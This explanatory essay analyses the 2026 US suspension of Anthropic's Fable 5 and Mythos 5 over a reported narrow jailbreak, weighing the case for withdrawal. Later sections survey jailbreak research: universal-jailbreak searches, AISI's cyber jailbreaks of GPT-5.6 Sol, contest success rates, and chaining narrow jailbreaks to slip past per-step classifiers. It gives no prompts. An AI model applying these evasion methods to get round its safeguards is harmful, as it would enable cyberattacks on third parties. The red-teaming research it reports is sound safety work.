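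Anthropic could accept that sentence and still deny that it describes this case. The company says that Mythos 5's abilities make it uniquely attractive to malicious actors. The dispute is about whether Amazon's technique gave access to those abilities, and Sacks offered no technical evidence that it did. He said his account was what he believed to be true after "a number of conversations with folks inside and outside government".

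Other officials were just as confident. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that the arguments of Anthropic's chief executive did not move them, because they felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings were enough to raise national security concerns. They may have had good reason to worry, since a gap in the safeguards around such a capable model could be larger than it first appears. But a reason to worry that attackers could gain from the jailbreak is weaker than evidence that they had.

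### What the unpublished report could settle

The report may already contain part of the missing comparison. Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, but she doesn't give their results. The report would support Anthropic if Fable 5 found only what Opus found, but Anthropic's central claim would be wrong if Fable 5 matched Mythos on flaws that Opus missed. The report could also show how difficult the planted flaws were and how much expert work went into the test scripts. Perhaps most usefully, it could show whether the researchers tried harder tasks and failed or never tried them.

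The government may have relied on evidence besides Amazon's report. In the first version of its 12 June statement, which Willison (2026) copied that night, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report". It later changed this to a report that "we believe is the basis" of the directive, and by 30 June it stated plainly that the order had followed Amazon's report. But CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, CNAS refers to researchers at several other companies, and Kessler told Congress that the government had done its own evaluation. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers only the Amazon findings.

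If Amazon's researchers never tried harder tasks, even the full report wouldn't show the most the technique can do, and someone would have to run a new test to find out. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so outsiders can no longer easily run that test on the public model. Anthropic could run it with the old classifier, and perhaps CAISI, which has already tested both versions of the safeguards, could too.

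## What is the case for withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak?

A supporter of the June order could accept that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new and still want Fable 5 offline. The officials based their case largely on what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed further, and on how Anthropic behaved before and after the warning.

### The officials' reasons

The government's main technical reason was that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On this view, only the safeguards kept the public from hacking skills that Anthropic itself had withheld from general release in April. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Any model at or above that bar, the official said, would have to go through the administration so that the government could first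 harden its own defences. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless puts the government's case in legal terms in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, Loveless writes, and a dual-use frontier model falls squarely within their purpose.

Reports differ on how much the jailbreak exposed. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached "portions" of the Mythos model. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. The public evidence doesn't support this stronger claim. Anthropic responded on 12 June that the findings disclosed to it gave "no Mythos-specific uplift", and that its safeguards made Fable 5 comparable in risk to models already on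 the market.

Officials also objected to the company's conduct. One told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true. Anthropic said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal one. The two sides disagree about whether it is reckless to release a model that its developer expects to be jailbroken.

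Anthropic's own warnings made its position harder to defend. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official says that colleagues who had heard Amodei liken the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb were baffled when he would not take the model down over a known flaw. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* quotes him as saying in 2023, with science and biology in mind, that "a jailbreak could be life or death". A company that describes its products this way can expect a government to react strongly to any gap in their safeguards. But Amodei's rhetoric is poor evidence of how dangerous this gap was.

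### Launching before the review body existed

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for voluntary reviews of new models but gave the government no official role in approving them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios reported the officials' complaint that Anthropic had failed to honour the order, but not what they thought the company should have done. The Decoder's explanation, apparently its own reading of the complaint, is that Anthropic launched without waiting for the government to set up the clearinghouse that could have signed off on the release.

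Fox Business cites several sources as saying the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the order. If so, officials had some reason to feel let down. For a model this capable, the lack of a working review body could be a reason to delay its release.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, an instalment of his AI newsletter, that the new testing process was not due to start until 31 July and could take up to 30 days. To wait for the results, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for 52 days before the tests began and up to 82 before they ended. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken a rule by launching when it did. Anthropic had also worked with the US government and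 the UK's AI Security Institute to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

### Whether Anthropic refused to delay

The claim that Anthropic refused to delay the launch seems to rest on one ambiguous sentence. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the order, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to "pause releasing the latest models." Gotchaa Lab's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), a commentary for Malaysian businesses that lists the Axios article among its references, says outright that officials asked Anthropic to delay the launch and that it refused.

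But the models had been out for three days when the official spoke. Axios' report the next day and Politico's sources place the request on Friday 12 June, and a source close to Anthropic says officials had not objected to the launch date. So the official most likely meant the talks on 12 June, and Anthropic probably never refused a request to delay.

It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to withdraw the model after the launch. According to Politico's administration sources, Amodei spoke to senior officials in three calls that Friday. He argued that a specific jailbreak did not pose the same risk as one that removed all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official described "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that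 nobody had begged or asked, and that the White House had just set its 90-minute deadline. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic being willing to discuss a repair but unwilling to take the model offline before it had seen the evidence.

Some officials wanted export controls before anyone reported the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before the launch of Fable 5, after disputes over which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the administration acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor, which published that article, that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak. If officials had several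 motives, their severe response is weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was severe.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to cut ties with the company. David Sacks insisted that the earlier feuds had nothing to do with the decision. Neither offered a technical case, but there is a better case for withdrawal that doesn't depend on anyone's motives or conduct.

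### One jailbreak as evidence of others

A narrow jailbreak found days after launch may be a sign that the model's safeguards are weak and that broader jailbreaks exist. It is weaker evidence of this if good safeguards often have narrow jailbreaks too.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 newly launched models have weak safeguards and 900 have strong ones. Before any report comes in, a given model has a 10% chance of being weak. Somebody finds and reports a narrow jailbreak early on in 99 of the 100 weak models. The table shows how a report changes the 10% chance under two assumptions about the strong models.

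| How often strong safeguards have an early narrow jailbreak | Weak models with a report | Strong models with a report | Chance that a reported model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 810 | 99 of 909, or about 11% |
| 20% | 99 | 180 | 99 of 279, or about 35% |

Finding a narrow jailbreak more than triples the chance that a model's safeguards are weak if well-protected models usually don't have one, but barely changes that chance if nearly all models do.

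The first row is probably closer to the truth. CNAS notes that testers found narrow jailbreaks even in the system where every attempt at a universal jailbreak failed. An official who would withdraw a model at 11% risk should also have objected to launching it at 10%, since the jailbreak report hardly changed the risk.

The officials can reply that "a narrow jailbreak" is too vague a description of what Amazon found, because the details of a jailbreak can matter much more than the fact that someone found one. The technique was simple, and researchers found it within two days. Suppose people find a jailbreak this simple, this early, in 60% of weak models but only 15% of strong ones. Then 60 of the 100 weak models and 135 of the 900 strong ones produce a report, and the chance that a reported model is weak rises to about 31%.

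Anthropic can counter that testers had attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. If such a search would find none in 30% of weak models and 90% of strong ones, 18 of the 60 weak models and about 122 of the 135 strong ones remain, which brings the chance that the model is weak back down to about 13%. This step is valid only if the original 10% was estimated without taking the testing into account. With numbers like these, the argument supports an urgent search for broader jailbreaks more clearly than it supports immediate withdrawal.

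### Several narrow jailbreaks together

A cyberattack takes several steps, and an attacker could use a different narrow jailbreak for each one instead of finding a single jailbreak that unlocks them all. Two entrants in Anthropic's 2025 contest cleared every level this way.

The danger can grow quickly with the number of narrow jailbreaks. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of unlocking any given step. One jailbreak then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the whole attack. With ten jailbreaks the chance is about 12%, and with 20 it is about 52%. A developer that judged each jailbreak on its own could correctly call all 20 minor and still leave most of the steps unlocked.

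Gotchaa Lab describes, in general terms, a related weakness in classifiers that judge each step separately. Such a classifier may pass every step even though the steps are dangerous together. Anthropic keeps customer traffic for 30 days partly to catch such attacks, so the company accepts that the problem is real.

In practice, jailbreaks overlap much more than in the example. In Anthropic's earlier test with ten weapons questions, far more reports adequately answered the easiest question than the hardest. Twenty techniques that all unlock the easy steps are not enough to carry out an attack. The developer can also fix one gap while the attacker looks for the next, and each additional technique gives the developer's staff another chance to notice the attacker's account.

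An attacker can use other tools for the easy steps of an attack. If Fable 5 is better than its competitors at only one step, such as writing a difficult exploit, a single jailbreak for that step may be enough. The number of open jailbreaks then matters less than whether any of them gives access to the step that other models can't do.

It is unclear how far this argument applies to June 2026, because the other companies that contacted officials may have found different techniques or the same one. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that only one potential jailbreak had reached the government. If the other companies had separate findings, officials had a better reason for alarm than the Amazon report alone gave them.

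### Reversible suspension, irreversible attack

Anthropic can switch a withdrawn model back on, as it did on 1 July, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. It therefore makes sense to risk withdrawing a model unnecessarily, even if such an attack is fairly unlikely.

But a temporary withdrawal also has permanent effects. While Mythos 5 was offline, defenders could not use it to find flaws in their own software, and attackers kept using whatever tools they had. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director whom Mowshowitz quotes, said security leaders had been warning of a "closing window" for building defences before attackers fully exploit frontier AI. In an open letter quoted by the law firm Steptoe, security experts complained that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". A flaw that a defender would have repaired in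 June may still be open when an intruder finds it in July, so the suspension could contribute to the kind of attack that officials wanted to prevent.

Trust is also slow to return. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the move made some foreign governments doubt whether they could depend on American AI. Companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers because they now had to plan for political risk, Alex Stamos told The Verge, and those contracts didn't end when Fable 5 came back.

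Officials could have avoided part of this harm by leaving Mythos 5 available. Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the Mythos 5 partners already had permission to use the cyber abilities those safeguards restrict. Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, says a control on Fable 5 alone would at least have let the defensive work continue.

A suspension that is sensible on the first day may not be sensible on the tenth. Suppose a major attack would cost $10 billion and each day without the model costs $50 million (again, invented numbers). A day offline is worth its cost if keeping the model online that day would add more than a 0.5% chance of such an attack. An official who has just read an alarming report may, in good faith, put the added chance at 1% and suspend the model. If a week of testing then lowers the estimate to 0.1%, the official should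 restore the model, even though some risk remains and an attack would cost as much as before.

Officials therefore needed to say what finding would end the suspension. Press reports contain at least four versions of their answer:

- Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.
- An official whom Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes from Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks.
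- Officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise.
- A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that it might come down to a change of attitude at Anthropic, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

Anthropic could meet the first condition with a repair, but it had no control over the second, and the third may be impossible for any developer to meet. The fourth isn't a technical condition. Lutnick's letter, as quoted by Mowshowitz, applied "until further notice". According to Fortune (2026), when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The suspension proved reversible, but on 12 June neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell when or on what terms it would end.

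### Safeguards as the condition of release

Anthropic offered a model of this class to the public only once it considered the safeguards strong enough. The argument for withdrawal is that if the release depended on those safeguards, their failure removes the justification for it, regardless of what the first person to bypass them found.

Mowshowitz reports an analogy for this reasoning, although he rejects its conclusion here. A bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The harm is trivial, but the keeper still has to deal with a loose bear. Mowshowitz says he would accept the point in many other AI safety cases. He thinks nothing had gone wrong in this one, because the model was repairing insecure code on request, which defenders need it to do.

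Like Moussouris's similar claim, this overlooks Fable 5's initial refusal. Anthropic has a better answer, which is that the strategy it described had several layers. Classifiers were meant to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and monitoring was meant to detect and stop the ones that succeeded. Anthropic never justified the release by claiming that nobody could get past the safeguards. Narrow jailbreaks are expected under this strategy, so finding one doesn't show that the strategy has failed.

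With that answer, Anthropic also commits itself to saying what would count as a failure. Examples would be a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop, a narrow jailbreak that gave attackers some of the abilities unique to Mythos, or a successful attack that the monitoring missed for weeks. In any of these cases, Anthropic could no longer claim that the safeguards kept the risk close to that of other models, and by its own reasoning the case for keeping the model online would be weak.

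Officials may still object that a company shouldn't be able to excuse a defect by predicting it. Anthropic chose the standard, ran many of the tests and earned money from the release, while the potential victims of a cyberattack had no say. But the government took part in the testing and, by the company's account, approved the launch. An official who accepted imperfect safeguards on 9 June needed to point to something in Amazon's report that was worse than expected.

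### Deciding before the facts are in

A first report rarely shows how broadly a jailbreak works. On 12 June, officials had a finding at most three days old about a model whose full abilities few people had tested. If they waited for a thorough study and the jailbreak turned out to be broad, attackers might have been using it in the meantime. On this argument, the model should be offline during the study.

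The officials don't seem to have made quite this precautionary argument. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, a White House official says they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei was the one who asked for more time and information. Still, if the NSA confirmed only that the technique worked, how widely it applied remained unknown, and a precautionary case is easier to defend than a claim of proof that nobody outside the government can check. Rozenshtein (2026) makes a similar point about the law in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writing that the Commerce Department would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a preventive measure, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient.

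But officials face the same uncertainty after every new report of a jailbreak. If that were enough to justify withdrawing a model, anyone with a plausible claim of a jailbreak could take any model offline. Officials would need some initial sign that this technique might unlock more than most, such as success on a task that weaker models can't do. They would also need to know who else has the technique. Another two days of testing adds little risk if a few researchers have kept it to themselves, but could allow serious harm if it is circulating among criminals.

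Testing can also quickly reduce the uncertainty about the jailbreak. Mowshowitz, too, suggests comparing the jailbroken Fable 5 with older models on a real, unrepaired flaw that only Mythos had been able to exploit. If the jailbroken model did well, that would vindicate the officials. Failure on one flaw would not prove the technique harmless, but failures on a dozen would make a long suspension hard to defend.

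Someone has to decide whether the model stays online during those days. Anthropic knows the model best, but loses money and customers if it goes offline. Transformer, a publication about AI, condemns the June order as arbitrary, yet holds that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Amodei had partly endorsed this view in an essay published days before the order and quoted by Rozenshtein. He wrote that the government should have the power to block a model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". His rule requires an assessment before a block, whereas the precautionary argument would block the model while the assessment is under way.

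Mowshowitz partly accepts that reversal. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand that a company take a model like Fable 5 offline for a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He considers the concern about Fable 5 nonsense, but thinks that for practical political reasons Anthropic should have taken the model down on 12 June and argued afterwards.

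## Does a large user base count against withdrawal?

When a model is taken down before the arguments are heard, users go without it in the meantime. Anthropic stressed this loss on 12 June, when it objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number is almost certainly far too high for Fable 5. Even an accurate number wouldn't be enough to settle whether to withdraw the model, because its importance depends on how much each user lost and on whether a popular model attracts more attackers.

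### How many people used Fable 5

There seems to be no public count of Fable 5's users. The model had been out for three days. According to Verdict, Anthropic offered it to developers through the API and to customers on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, which leaves out free users.

Anthropic's revenue puts a rough upper limit on how many paying subscribers Fable 5 could have had. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* reports that most new subscribers choose Pro, the cheapest plan, at $20 a month. At that price, 200 million subscribers would bring in $12 billion every three months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* puts the company's entire revenue for April to June at $11.6 billion, and much of its growth came from businesses. Fable 5 therefore can't have had hundreds of millions of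 paying subscribers.

The estimates for Claude as a whole are larger but hard to compare. AI Directory, a second-hand source, reports about 7.4 million monthly users of the mobile app in December 2025 and 11.3 million daily users on 2 March 2026. It also reports about 176 million visitors to the website in December, a count that can include the same person several times. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (Charles River Associates, 2026) found that Google's Gemini had roughly 25 times as many mobile users as Claude.

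Claude was growing quickly, though. Epoch AI surveyed US adults in March and April and found that Claude was the only AI service with a statistically significant rise in weekly use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* cites an announcement by Mike Krieger of Anthropic. At that rate, Claude would gain 100 million accounts in a little over three months, but sign-ups include people who try it once and never return.

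Anthropic may have meant everyone who has ever used Claude, or everyone who uses other companies' products that run on Claude. A bank's chatbot, for example, can serve millions of people through one API account. But few businesses would have moved such a product to Fable 5 within three days. Anthropic may also have been describing the kind of product that a recall rule would affect. None of these readings gives the number of people who lost Fable 5 on 12 June.

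### Comparing the two sides

The more users a model has, the more people lose a service if it is withdrawn, and the more people could misuse it if it stays online. These two numbers don't necessarily grow together. An attacker with a working jailbreak needs only one account, whether the model has ten thousand other users or ten million, and can harm people who don't use the model.

A simple formula sets the harm that a withdrawal prevents against the value that users lose. Withdrawing a model for t days is worth its cost if

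A × p × L > N × v × t

where:

- A is the number of attackers who would use the jailbreak technique during those days
- p is the added chance that each attacker succeeds because of the technique
- L is the loss from one successful attack
- N is the number of users
- v is the value each user loses per day by having to use the next-best model

As an invented example, suppose a model has 10 million users, and withdrawing it for 14 days costs each user $0.50 a day. The total cost is $70 million. Suppose also that 200 attackers would use the jailbreak, and that it raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack by 0.1 percentage points. Withdrawal then prevents 0.2 attacks on average, so it is worthwhile only if one attack would cost more than $350 million.

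The next table shows what happens if the model has ten times as many users. The effect depends on how many of the added users are attackers.

| Users | Attackers | Cost of 14 days offline | Attacks prevented, on average | Withdrawal pays if one attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 | $70 million | 0.2 | $350 million |
| 100 million | 200 | $700 million | 0.2 | $3.5 billion |
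| 100 million | 600 | $700 million | 0.6 | about $1.2 billion |
| 100 million | 2,000 | $700 million | 2 | $350 million |

A larger user base counts heavily against withdrawal if the number of attackers stays at 200, but it makes no difference if that number grows in proportion to the number of users. With one attacker for every 50,000 users, A equals N ÷ 50,000, so N appears on both sides of the formula and cancels.

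The number of attackers probably grows more slowly than the number of users. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick named foreign military intelligence services as the danger. These are few and would seek access to a powerful model however popular it was. Small-time criminals are more likely to try whatever tool they already use, so their number may rise with a model's popularity. But only attackers who know the technique count, and there may be very few of them if the researchers who found it kept it to themselves.

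Anthropic's appeal to scale is therefore reasonable as long as each user loses something substantial. If 200 million people each lost one cent a day, they would lose $2 million a day in total, less than the $5 million in the example with 10 million users.

If p is zero, withdrawal is not worthwhile, however large L is, because attackers gain nothing from the technique. Anthropic's tests on other models suggest that p was close to zero for the outputs Amazon reported. The tests don't establish p for harder tasks, where even a small value could matter if one attack would cost billions.

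The formula also applies only if the developer repairs the fault before the model returns. Otherwise attackers can wait, and the withdrawal only postpones the harm. If the developer can make the repair while the model stays online, that is usually less disruptive.

If the number of users counts against withdrawal, a developer could make its model harder to withdraw by releasing it as widely and quickly as possible. Officials can't sensibly respond by ignoring the losses of ordinary users, who did nothing wrong. But they have a stronger reason to look for serious faults before a wide release, while the model still has few users.

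### What users lost

For most users, v was probably small. Anthropic left all its other models running, so people who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. They could also use a rival such as GPT-5.5. Few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Even $0.50 a day may be too high an estimate for an ordinary subscriber, since a Pro plan costs about $0.67 a day and includes other Claude models.

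Some users lost much more. Fortune (2026) quoted Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, as writing that Fable 5 beat basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". Anthropic told Fortune that it recommended the model for customers' most challenging work, including projects that might run overnight, such as a review of all of a company's code. A team in the middle of such a project might have had to supervise a weaker model more closely or postpone the work.

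An average can hide large differences in how much users lose. If 100,000 people lose $50 a day and 9.9 million lose nothing, the total is the same as if 10 million people each lose $0.50 a day. The number of people doing work that only Fable 5 could do is therefore a better guide to the cost than the number of accounts.

These losses are consistent with Anthropic's claim that weaker models could match what the jailbreak obtained, because the withdrawal removed everything Fable 5 did better than those models. In the formula, p can be almost zero even when v is large.

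Businesses had to deal with the shutdown at once. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called it a warning for managers who buy such technology. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* describes companies in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days without recourse. That overstates the loss for companies that could switch to Opus 4.8, although they still had to update and test their software. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer because Anthropic restored its own platforms first.

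The order also created work for companies with international staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider internal controls that account for users' nationality.

Subscribers lost most of an introductory offer too. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra charge until 22 June, but switched it off on 12 June. When the model returned, Anthropic made up for part of the loss by including it until 7 July for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made the model slightly less useful to programmers.

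Anthropic could in principle have kept the models available to its American employees and removed access only for its foreign employees, since an employer normally knows its staff's nationality. From 26 to 30 June, the foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

The suspension had no obvious effect on Anthropic's revenue. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the April to June quarter, which included nearly all of the suspension. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the following quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45%. He considers this slow growth by Anthropic's standards, but attributes it to causes such as unpopular models and stronger competition, not to the suspension. Revenue is also a poor measure of users' losses, since a customer who went back to Opus 4.8 was still paying Anthropic.

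### What defenders lost

Security experts objected to the order mainly because it took tools away from people who repair software. According to The Decoder, signers of the June open letter also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates "a massive imbalance at the worst possible time", because policy restricts defenders but not attackers.

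This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked much security work, and The Decoder notes that security professionals dismissed its safeguards as overkill on launch day, so defenders who had only Fable 5 lost a model that often refused to help. The Glasswing partners had Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, and they lost access for at least 14 days. They may have been able to fall back on Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover, but Anthropic's statement doesn't mention that model.

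The signers weakened their case by also arguing that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding flaws. If GPT-5.5 is nearly as good, defenders can use it instead. The argument is stronger if it distinguishes defenders from attackers. Glasswing partners could use the full abilities of Mythos 5 for long searches through their own code, while an attacker using the Amazon technique could, as far as anyone has shown publicly, get only a few simple results from Fable 5. Withdrawing both models could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

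The comparison also has to include attacks that happen because defenders lost a tool. In the worked example, withdrawal prevents 0.2 attacks on average. But if flaws that defenders would have repaired during those 14 days lead to an average of 0.3 attacks of the same size, withdrawal causes more harm than it prevents. A larger L then weakens the case for withdrawal.

### What the formula leaves out

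The average loss per attack can depend almost entirely on a disaster whose probability nobody knows how to estimate. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 would each cost $10 million, and the other would disable a national power grid and cost $500 billion. The average is about $510 million, which is above the $350 million threshold in the example. If the disaster happens in one attack in 2,000 instead, the average falls to about $260 million, and withdrawal would cost more than it saves. Officials and Anthropic could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about how likely the disaster is.

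People may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance, since premiums usually add up to more than the insurer pays out. An official who takes this view could support withdrawal at a somewhat lower L than the formula requires, provided the technique gives attackers some real advantage.

The formula counts a lost dollar the same no matter who loses it. In the worked example, each user loses $7 over two weeks, while a successful attack might ruin a small company or close a hospital's emergency department. Many users would accept losing $7 to prevent that. But users, like the victims of an attack, may have no say in what they lose. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) contrasts the June order with the 2019 US restrictions on Huawei, which targeted a foreign company. The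 June order cut off an American company's own customers, including Americans, and users abroad had no vote for the government that issued it.

Officials and Anthropic also have incentives that could bias their decisions. The public may blame an official for an attack that follows a decision to leave a model online, but is less likely to notice the work that millions of users couldn't finish because a model was withdrawn. Officials therefore have a reason to give too little weight to users' losses. Anthropic has a reason to give too little weight to the risk of an attack, because it loses revenue and customers when a model goes offline, while other people would bear most of the damage from an attack.

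The backups that customers arrange after a withdrawal add to its cost. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. If each spent $10,000 (an invented figure) on a backup, the total would be about $120 million, more than the direct cost of the withdrawal in the worked example. Some of these organisations would have wanted a backup anyway, because any online service can fail.

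Customers may find it especially hard to plan if they suspect that politics influenced the decision. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a federal judge had already found that the government's measures against Anthropic in an earlier dispute with the Pentagon appeared designed to punish the company. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that the government could impose similar restrictions again, and that these could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome.

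## Would the same rule remove every frontier model from sale?

If officials applied the standard behind the June order to the whole industry, Anthropic argued on 12 June, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The argument has two premises:

1. Every frontier model on sale has at least one narrow jailbreak.
2. The government should withdraw any model that has a narrow jailbreak.

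It follows that the government should withdraw every frontier model on sale. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the two premises. Some people would accept both premises and the conclusion, because they want frontier models off the market until safeguards improve. The officials who let Fable 5 return in July don't seem to hold that view.

Officials can act only on jailbreaks they know about. A model that nobody had tested would stay on sale, however weak its safeguards, so in practice the rule would remove every model that skilled people had examined and reported on.

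The evidence for the first premise is strong. It is much less clear that the government ever held the second.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested how well the flagship models of four companies resisted universal jailbreaks. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,500 combinations on each model, 1,000 picked at random by software and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as universal if it met the three-quarters criterion in at least one of the five domains.

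| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

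*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok on cyber requests alone at $24 for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

These results establish the first premise for Grok and Gemini, since a technique that unlocks three-quarters of a domain also unlocks specific behaviours within it. They don't settle the premise for Fable 5 and Sol, because the researchers counted only universal jailbreaks. A combination that unlocked half of the cyber requests on Sol would have been recorded as a failure.

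The zeros don't rule out even universal jailbreaks. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, but the test can't distinguish a model with no universal jailbreaks from one with thousands that are hard to find by chance.

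The researchers did not test methods that adapt to a model's responses, or long tasks in which a model uses tools, as an intruder might want it to. They sent each request as a single message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. Their automated grader also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks across all five domains. These limits mostly lead to undercounting, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

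The Fable 5 result also comes from a slightly better protected model than the one officials objected to in June, because Anthropic had since added the classifier against Amazon's technique.

### What more determined testers found

OpenAI's own *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published on the day of the model's public release, provides the missing evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol. It discloses that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific techniques before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

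FAR.AI's zero successes and the institute's repeated successes are compatible. The institute's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system and the exact wording of its policies, and they saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers have no such access. FAR.AI's result suggests that cheap, publicly known methods don't break Sol, while the institute's shows that skilled people with inside information can break it.

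OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, an attacker succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks early in the testing and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

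OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model. This claim goes beyond the first premise, which is only about narrow jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in this view, because it makes their failures look normal, but outside testers have reached similar conclusions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the models of 2025, Davies reported that his team had eventually jailbroken every frontier model it had tested, although improved safeguards had made the work much harder.

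More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan tests AI models and runs public contests in which people try to break them. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, participants broke all 24 ranked models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

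Attackers can keep trying, so even a success rate of 0.3% per attempt can let them through eventually. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts and a 95% chance after 1,000. In practice attempts aren't independent, and the developer may close the account first.

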